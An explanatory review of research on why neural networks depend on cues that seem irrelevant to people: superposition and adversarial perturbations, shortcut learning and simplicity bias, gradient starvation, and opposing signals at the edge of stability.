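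(wₜ − wₛ) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Among perturbations of a given length, the dot product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector it is multiplied by. The best perturbation is therefore proportional to the encoder's transpose times the difference between the two class vectors:

δ ∝ Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Suppose a network has four inputs, each the evidence for one of four classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two dimensions, so it stores the classes as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and uses the same vectors to read out the scores. An attacker who wants to change the answer from class 1 to class 2 has to increase the margin, which is the class 2 score minus the class 1 score. The difference between the two classes' vectors is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four stored vectors are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which are the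 amounts the margin changes per unit increase in each input. The attacker should therefore lower inputs 1 and 4 and raise inputs 2 and 3. Changing each by e increases the margin by 4e. If each class had its own dimension, only inputs 1 and 2 would matter, and the margin would increase by 2e.

The extra 2e can cause a wrong prediction. If the evidence for the four classes is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the stored point is (0.6 − 0.1, 0.3 − 0.1) = (0.5, 0.2), and the network correctly predicts class 1. With e = 0.1, the evidence becomes 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the stored point is now (0.3, 0.4), so the network predicts class 2. A network with four dimensions would compare 0.5 with 0.4 and correctly predict class 1.

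The size of the advantage depends on how the attacker's perturbation is limited. If the limit is on its total length instead of on the change to each input, the two-dimensional network's margin moves only about 1.4 times as far as the four-dimensional one's.

### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on larger versions of this task. Because the right answer is always the class with the most evidence, they could recompute it after every attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the right one. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, to compare the perturbations PGD found with those given by the formula. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random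 perturbations.

A close match is expected here because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the margin. The formula also holds when no directions overlap, so the match by itself is not evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. Two attacks that do not compute the network's gradient provide a slightly stronger test. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, their similarities to the formula were 0.79 and 0.55.

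Experiments that vary the amount of superposition give much better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any size tested. With the width fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Accuracy also fell in five-dimensional networks, from 92.0% to 33.5%, as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

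They also tested whether superposition can explain why perturbations transfer from one network to another. Rotating all the stored directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbation. They propose that the data leads separately trained networks to similar arrangements, because a network does best to avoid overlap between features that are often active together.

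When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When some inputs tended to be active in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. In a third dataset, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active at the same time. The networks then learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

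These results make transfer between networks weaker evidence that perturbations carry real patterns. That inference relied on chance details differing from one network to another, but two networks that learn from similar data can share chance details of how they store features.

### Tests in image classifiers

Photographs don't come with a list of features to check against, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer of image classifiers, where each class has a known vector. They mainly used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They inserted a narrow layer before the last one, and its width determined how many classes had to share each dimension.

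If overlap shapes attacks, a perturbation that turns a truck into a car should also shift the scores of unrelated classes in a predictable pattern. In one example, such a perturbation raised the score for ships and lowered it for horses. The researchers used the class vectors alone to predict how much each unrelated class's score should shift, then compared these predictions with the actual shifts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other designs, ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, showed the same trend.

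The pattern also appeared without the narrow layer. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, reduces the number of dimensions the network uses. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, that number fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

This is good evidence that overlap affects the form of an attack. It is weaker evidence that overlap is why attacks succeed, and one of the paper's own controls points the other way:

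| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on corrupted images rises with width while accuracy under attack hardly does, and they argue from this that narrow networks are not simply worse at everything. But the last row is a problem for the superposition view, because with ten dimensions most of the overlap between classes was gone and the network was still almost as vulnerable as before. Overlap in the last layer therefore can't be the main cause of the vulnerability in these networks. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but nobody knows the full set of features in those layers.

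The explanation of transfer also has a limit. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly in every run, with cats near dogs. Stevinson and colleagues then fine-tuned a network already trained on about 14 million other photographs to classify CIFAR-10 images. It was almost always right, but the classes were now about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If perturbations transfer between these networks, a shared arrangement of classes in the last layer is not the reason.

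### Adversarial training and superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network robust should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this link in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where features sat in opposite pairs, so that each overlapped with only one other. As predicted, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average overlap between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained network.

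Gorton and Lewis then studied versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates a layer's activity using just a few of them at a time. The approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries. In the last group of layers, an ordinary image activated 126 entries on average, compared with 351 for an image perturbed by PGD and 128 for one perturbed by a simpler one-step attack.

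Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism using the same kind of small network. One dataset had 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. At every level of sparsity tested, adversarially trained networks stopped storing the 70 weak features and no others. Ordinary networks kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

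The exact split depends a good deal on the experiment's design. When features are zero 90% of the time, an active weak feature in this dataset has a value of about 0.19, while the attacker's budget, a tenth of the average input's length, is about 0.9. That is several times what the attacker needs to erase or fake a weak feature, so storing one has little benefit. "Non-robust" also means only "weak" here, because the network reconstructs its input instead of predicting labels. Elimadi calls the setup an approximation for this reason.

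If the mechanism is right, it complicates Gorton and Lewis's case. Adversarial training would remove fragile features first, and superposition would fall as a result. Lower superposition in a robust ResNet-18 would then be consistent with the view that vulnerability comes from fragile patterns in the data.

Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the dictionary. Fifty entries with equal shares count as 50 effective features, and the count is lower if a few entries dominate. Adversarial training as much as doubled the count in simple two-class tasks, but cut it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the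 deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Wide networks with easy tasks tended to gain features, and narrow networks with hard tasks tended to lose them.

The two sets of ResNet-18 results use different images and measures, and neither measure counts features directly. Another reason for caution, which Shi and colleagues cite, is that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The small networks are still the strongest evidence, because researchers know every feature in them and can vary the overlap themselves.

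### How much superposition explains

The researchers who developed this view claim less for it than the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper suggests. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition matters in practice and acknowledged compelling explanations that do not involve it. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, but accept that they cannot measure its contribution in real networks because they cannot change it directly there. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements explanations based on the data. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and that weakness may differ between networks.

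The two kinds of explanation are compatible. According to Stevinson and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends partly on how a network stores it. The same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them.

Superposition might also explain the strongest evidence for the opposing view, which is that networks trained on perturbed images with apparently wrong labels learned to classify real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. In the four-class example, every attack towards class 2 raises input 2, which is real evidence for class 2. The changes to inputs 1 and 3 depend on the starting class and cancel out when attacks come equally from all the other classes. A new network trained on these perturbed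 inputs could learn to rely on input 2 and so do well on ordinary data. Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation in image classifiers.

On this view, a perturbation that looks like meaningless noise could be a combination of small amounts of many unrelated features, each of which a person might recognise if it appeared alone at full strength. An explanation that listed those features and their overlaps could be both faithful and readable. People would understand it but would not accept it as a reason for the answer, because a slight increase in the evidence for ships is no reason to call a truck a car.

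## The view that networks take the easiest useful cue

Some of the cues that decide a network's answers are easy for people to see. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. A radiologist could recognise the token but would not accept it as a reason to diagnose pneumonia.

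On this view, when several cues predict the label, a network learns the easiest one first and may never learn the rest. How easy a cue is to learn has little to do with whether a person would consider it relevant, so it is normal for a network to rely on one that seems irrelevant to people.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. An ordinary test set can therefore expose overfitting but not a shortcut.

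Their smallest example is a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape would have worked just as well during training, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images showed that shape was the intended cue, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

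### Ignoring a harder cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions even when a network could represent complicated ones. Researchers had mostly credited it with helping large networks generalise. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make networks ignore most of the useful information in their input.

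They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the two labels. If high values of a cue always mean one label and low values the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the values fall into five bands with alternating labels, it needs four. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled one cue's values across the test examples, so that it no longer matched the labels, and left everything else unchanged. With two labels, accuracy falls to 50% if the network depends entirely on the shuffled cue and stays the same if the network doesn't use it.

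In one experiment, a network's inputs contained one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues had no effect. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. A network trained without the digits told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs alone would have been nearly enough.

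If the digit always indicates the correct label, a network can ignore the photograph without losing accuracy. In another experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each of the complex cues was right 100% of the time. The networks still used only the simple cue, which was easier to learn, and their accuracy was about 95% on new data from the same conditions. Neither adversarial training nor combining the predictions of several networks solved the problem on these datasets.

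### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues explain how learning one cue can stop a network from learning another. This mechanism follows from the cross-entropy loss. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

Take a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a network with a single output f(x), which is positive when the network favours +1. The margin m = y × f(x) is positive when the network is right, and grows as it becomes more confident. The loss on the example and the probability q that the network gives to the wrong answer are

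L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and q = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives −q. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight w is then

dL/dw = −q × y × df/dw

The factor q multiplies the gradient for every weight, whichever cue the weight responds to. At the start of training, the margin m is about 0, so q is about 0.5. Once m reaches 4, q is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. The example then provides about 1/28 as much signal for learning any second cue as it did at the start, even if the first cue produced the entire margin.

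Suppose a network computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the label y is 1 or −1, x₁ is always 3y and x₂ is always y. Either cue is enough to classify every example. The margin is 3w₁ + w₂, and each step of gradient descent adds three times as much to w₁ as to w₂. If both weights start at 0, they are 1.2 and 0.4 when the margin reaches 4. The first cue contributes 3.6 of that margin and the second only 0.4. Without the first cue, w₂ would have to be 4, ten times as large, to give the same margin. If the first cue later reverses, the margin becomes −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2, and the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 96%, even though the second cue still indicates the right one.

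Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified case with two interacting features and a network whose output depends almost linearly on its weights. They also observed it in a small network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates of the data. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only one coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and changing the architecture did not help.

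If high confidence stops a network from learning more cues, limiting its confidence should let it learn them. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large outputs. They tested a version of it on celebrity photographs, training a network to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Without the penalty, average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy for blond men was only 40.4%. With it, average accuracy fell to 91.6% and accuracy for blond men rose to 83.2%. This fits the explanation, although they tuned four settings of the penalty for this task, which may account for some of the gain.

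### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how useful a cue is and how easy it is to use. They measured usefulness by predictivity, which is how often the cue gives the right label by itself, and ease by availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They hid two cues in lists of 100 numbers and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor.

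A classifier may be right to give an imperfect cue some weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the statistically best classifier would rely on each cue, and defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available cue minus the best classifier's. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they could favour the more available cue even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias.

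Linear models had little bias because noisy cues keep producing errors, and a linear model that trains on those errors for long enough ends up with the best weights whatever the scale of its inputs. In the two-cue example above, by contrast, the cues were perfect, so the gradient faded as soon as the model relied on either.

For wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule: the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of

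a × μ

where a is the factor that multiplies the cue and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The weaker cue therefore needs to be only about 1.24 times larger to win.

In images, size can make a cue more available. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even if its colour was less predictive. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, and perhaps why they use an object's texture, which fills more pixels than its outline. In photographs of birds on land or water, the background influenced networks more than its predictive value justified. Removing the background's colour, or patches of the background, made the networks better at recognising birds in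 unusual places.

On real data, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose as this correlation grew stronger.

### Easy features inside the network

Easy features can also dominate a network's internal activity even when the network has learned the hard ones perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave networks 32 binary inputs and two questions to answer about them. The easy question was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Each question had its own output, so the network could not use one feature in place of the other.

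The networks answered both questions correctly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed this gap but didn't close it. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the layer's activity varied most, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

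A feature's share of internal activity is therefore a poor measure of its influence. Each feature determined one output, and reversing the answer to the hard question took a smaller change to the layer. Researchers who look only at the largest patterns of activity could conclude that a network uses only simple cues when it also uses complex ones.

Networks don't always favour the easiest cue. In some experiments, more of the internal activity in ResNets reflected shape than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training.

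### Medical images and training without labels

Many image models now learn first from large collections of images without task labels, and researchers then train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) still found shortcuts in several such models. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

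Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of medical images. They trained a classifier on its internal activity to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined 2,597 older X-rays of patients without COVID-19 with a newer collection of 535 from many sources. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it was 100% on the older collection and only 75.2% on the newer one. It wrongly flagged 40% of the patients in the newer collection who did not have COVID-19.

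Kauffmann and colleagues used an attribution method that compares pairs of images, and traced the similarity between COVID-19 X-rays to written annotations on them. In another task, CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text, seemed to use a printed logo to recognise garbage trucks. When the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

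Two models trained with other methods used the truck itself, but they had a different weakness: they focused on people in photographs of fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences to the training tasks. Written words help CLIP match a picture with its caption. The other two models learned to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to do that. The easiest cue therefore depends on the task as well as the images.

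Models trained on images of tissue samples can retain a lot of information about which hospital an image came from. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) compared two models with the same design and the same images, one trained with cancer labels and one without. The model trained without labels captured more information about an image's institution. Its training favoured any feature that distinguished one image from another, whether or not it was related to cancer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a test of 20 tissue-image models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the patches more by centre than by biology.

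The review warns that a model can contain information about a hospital without using it for diagnosis, as was also true of much of the information about race in X-rays. In one study it covers, a researcher filtered signs of the hospital out of a model's internal activity. The AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the disease. On that data, the disease classifier needed little information about which hospital an image came from.

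### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can use a sentence's form in place of its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

Researchers trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on statements linking pairs such as Paris and France, with a different sentence pattern for each kind of relation. When a test statement used the pattern from training, the models completed 92% to 94% of the pairs correctly. With a pattern from another subject area, they completed only 40% to 51%. Accuracy was still at least 90% when key words were replaced with their opposites but the original pattern was kept. With random words in the same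 pattern, it fell to 24% or less. The model with 13 billion weights depended on the patterns about as much as the one with 1 billion.

These numbers overstate the problem, because the researchers deliberately made the statements vague. In one pattern, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. Those words don't show whether the second item should be a country or a musical genre, so the sentence pattern was a legitimate clue to the kind of answer required.

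Tests of existing models on ordinary instructions are better evidence, and their results were mixed. In judging sentiment, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate when the instructions were reworded in the expected pattern and 48% accurate when they were reworded in an unexpected one. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both cases, and its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a related problem in language-model agents trained by trial and error, which learn to call a tool because a certain cue is present, not because the task requires it.

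### When an easy cue is a mistake

A network can be wrong to use an easy cue in two ways. The cue may predict worse than an alternative on data like the training data, as the 95% cue did in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Or it may be the best predictor in training and fail only because conditions change. The second failure is weaker evidence that networks favour easy cues, because a perfect statistician with the same data might have chosen the same cue.

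In their best-known test, for example, Pezeshki and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell low digits from high ones. It scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on test images in which they had reversed the relation between colour and label. However, colour was not only the easier cue but also the better predictor in training. It matched 80% to 90% of the training labels, while the digit's shape could predict at most 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

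The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, the cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to encode each label using the rule

Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and encodes each label in 0.6 bits, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and encodes each label in 0.4 bits. The complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, so using the simple rule is rational until there are more than 5,000 examples.

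The same reasoning may explain part of Shah and colleagues' result. Their noisy cue gave no information about the label for one example in ten, leaving an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty per example. Learning the complex cue, which was perfect, would remove only that 0.1 bits, compared with a full bit if the noisy cue were absent. A network would therefore need about ten times as much data to justify learning the complex cue when the noisy one was available.

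Marty and colleagues tested their theory on digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which it predicted a switch between cues correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks actually switched. The networks used colour when they had little data and the digit's shape when they had more. In another version of the task, the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Simplicity bias protected networks from this shortcut by keeping them on the shape, which was the reliable cue, until they had enough data to switch to the watermarks.

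The theory does not explain why a cue is simple, because Marty and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by how much data a network needed to learn it. Part of the reason is the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum. The usual function, which replaces negative values with 0, was close to the best they could find for classifying ordinary images. Other functions did better on many tables of data, where a small change in the input can change the correct answer a lot.

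They also trained networks on images that joined a digit to a photograph, as Shah and colleagues had done. Networks with the usual function relied on the digit and performed at chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with a function chosen to favour photographs relied more on the photograph, although the training data was the same. After enough further training, these networks also came to rely mainly on the digit.

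People cannot always name the cues that are easy for a network. By Shah and colleagues' definition, a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is as simple as a cue can be, because it needs only one cut, but a person might see no pattern in the weights. Geirhos and colleagues count fine patterns that are almost invisible to people among the shortcuts that networks use. Some non-robust features may therefore be easy cues, and a network could rely on them for the same reason it relies on a metal token.

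## The view that a few unusual examples steer training

A cue can have a large effect on training without predicting the label well. The blue sky in CIFAR-10 is an example of what Rosenfeld and Risteski call an opposing signal. As a network relies more on blue backgrounds to identify planes, it does better on planes with blue backgrounds and worse on birds and ships that have them too.

On this view, groups of unusual examples limit how large a step training can take and cause much of the rise and fall in the loss, although they make up a small fraction of the data. The argument depends on how gradient descent behaves when its steps are almost too large.

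### The edge of stability

Suppose the loss depends on one weight, x, and has its minimum at 0:

L(x) = ½ a x²

Here a is the curvature, and the slope at x is ax. A step of gradient descent replaces x with x − ηax, which multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. With a step size η of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9. The weight jumps past the minimum every time but lands slightly closer, and after 20 steps the error is 12% of its original size. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 20 steps it is 6.7 times its original size. The error grows whenever the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

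A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Near any given point, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian can be treated as a separate one-variable problem, with the eigenvalue as its curvature. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If it exceeds 2/η, the weights swing back and forth along its eigenvector by growing amounts, however flat the loss is in the other directions.

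The textbook advice is therefore to keep the sharpness below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that networks do not stay below it, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They computed each gradient from the whole training set, which is unusual in practice but removes the randomness of sampling. The sharpness kept rising during training, which they named progressive sharpening. In one image network they trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

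With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and leveled off at the new limit. Using steps small enough to avoid the edge made training slower. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

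The one-variable formula predicts that the swings should grow until training fails. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why they do not, building on earlier work by Damian. If the weights swing a distance x to either side of a point w along the sharpest direction, the average loss at the two ends is about

L(w) + ½ x² S(w)

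where S is the sharpness. Swinging adds a cost proportional to the sharpness, so on average gradient descent drifts towards weights where the sharpness is lower. Once it falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and progressive sharpening resumes.

This explains why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability, but not why the sharpness rises. The 2024 paper describes that rise as theoretically unexplained. A year earlier, Rosenfeld and Risteski had proposed opposing signals as a cause.

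### Sky, wheels and colons

In their main experiment, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at each step. They tracked the loss on several groups of 20 images that stood out. One pair of groups was planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. Another pair was cars and trucks with prominent wheels and headlights.

When the loss on one group in a pair rose, the loss on the other fell, and at the next step they swapped. The swings grew until the loss on the whole training set spiked, and then they subsided. Other image networks behaved the same way, although their groups were different and appeared in a different order. The loss also rose on about half of all training images at any given step, but by much less than in these groups.

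They found similar pairs when they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web text. In one pair, a colon came before "the" in some examples and before a new line in others. Another pair came from the ends of quotations, where some writers put the period before the closing quotation mark and others put it after.

A photograph contains many things besides sky, so they also tested the ResNet-18 on a plain block of sky colour at different points in training. The network's predictions for the block settled quickly while its internal response grew fast. Then the predictions began to swing between "plane" and other classes from one step to the next. Over the rest of training, the internal response slowly shrank. Plain blocks of other colours and a photograph of mostly grass gave similar results. In VGG-11, another image network, the response shrank much less.

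This shrinking seems to depend on the swings. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a VGG-11 with steps too small to reach the edge of stability, its responses to the colours kept growing. They reason that when the weights swing too far towards "sky means plane", the loss on the other sky images and its gradient become large, which pushes the network to rely less on sky. If they are right, large steps partly counteract a network's preference for easy cues. The comparison is only suggestive, because a larger step size also changes other things about training.

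### Why a strong feature with mixed labels limits the step size

A small calculation shows how much a strong feature can matter. Suppose a sky feature has the value 10 in every image with a blue background, and 60% of those images are planes. The network has a single weight w for this feature, so its logit for "plane" is 10w, and its probability q of "plane" is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰ʷ). The average cross-entropy loss on the group is

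−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The slope of this loss with respect to w is 10(q − 0.6), so the minimum is at q = 0.6. The curvature is 10² × q(1 − q), which at the minimum is 100 × 0.24 = 24. If the feature had the value 1 instead of 10, the curvature there would be 0.24. The largest stable step is therefore about 8.3 for the weak feature, a hundred times the 0.083 for the strong one.

Such a feature can dominate even if it is rare. If only 5% of the training images have a blue background, the sky feature adds 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 to the curvature of the average loss. A feature of size 1 that appeared in every image, with the same mix of labels, would add a fifth as much.

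With a step size of 0.1, which is slightly too large, the weight does not settle at the minimum. If it starts nearby, its swings grow until q alternates between 0.89 and 0.31. When q is 0.89, the average loss is 0.11 on the planes and 2.22 on the other images. When q is 0.31, it is 1.18 on the planes and 0.37 on the others. This one-weight model reproduces the alternating losses that Rosenfeld and Risteski observed. Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024) found in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* that cycles like this one begin when the step size reaches 2 divided by the largest curvature at the minimum.

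This result requires a mixture of labels. If every sky image were a plane, q would approach 1 and the curvature would shrink, falling to 0.99 when q is 0.99. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) makes the same distinction: the loss has a minimum at finite weights only when the model cannot separate the data perfectly, and in that case the curvature limits the step size.

With squared error, however, the labels don't affect the curvature. The loss on an image is ½(10w − y)², where y is the label as a number, and its curvature with respect to w is 100 for any y. A strong feature can therefore limit the step size even if it always indicates the right answer. Whether the labels have to oppose each other for this to happen depends on the loss function.

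### How the sharpness could rise

In the one-weight example, the curvature at the minimum never changes. To show how it could grow during training, Rosenfeld and Risteski analysed a linear network with two layers and squared error. Its output is

c × (b · x + bₒ · xₒ)

where x holds the ordinary inputs and xₒ is the opposing feature, which is zero in all but a small fraction of examples. When xₒ is present, it raises the target by the same amount whether it is positive or negative. A linear network can't make use of that, so the best value of bₒ is 0. The curvature of the loss with respect to bₒ is α × c², where α is the average squared size of the opposing feature.

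They prove in their first theorem that if the opposing feature is large enough, the sharpness falls at the start of training while the network rapidly learns to ignore the feature. They prove in the second that the sharpness then rises to at least ⅝ × α × ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the length of the weights needed to fit the ordinary inputs. It rises because the network has to increase c to fit those inputs, and c also multiplies the opposing feature. If α is 50 and c² grows from 1 to 6, the curvature grows from 50 to 300, and the largest stable step falls from 0.04 to 0.0067. The network hardly uses the opposing feature by then, but a small error in bₒ raises the loss six times as much as before.

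The theorems do not cover the oscillation itself, which Rosenfeld and Risteski confirmed only in simulations. The model also omits partly useful cues, such as sky for recognising planes. Still, it led them to expect most of the curvature in a network's early layers, which have the most capacity to redirect a signal. After the first few training steps, almost all of the curvature in the ResNet-18 was in the first layer. In a small text model, it was mostly in the embedding layer.

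Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, object that Rosenfeld and Risteski do not measure how much sharpening occurs or relate it to properties of the data. They offer a different account, based on a linear network with one unit in each layer. When such a network has two layers of balanced size and fits its training data perfectly, its sharpness is at least

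(σ₁² / N) × √Q

The first factor is the average squared size of the N inputs along their strongest direction. Yoo and colleagues call Q the dataset's difficulty, and √Q is the length of the shortest set of weights that fits the labels.

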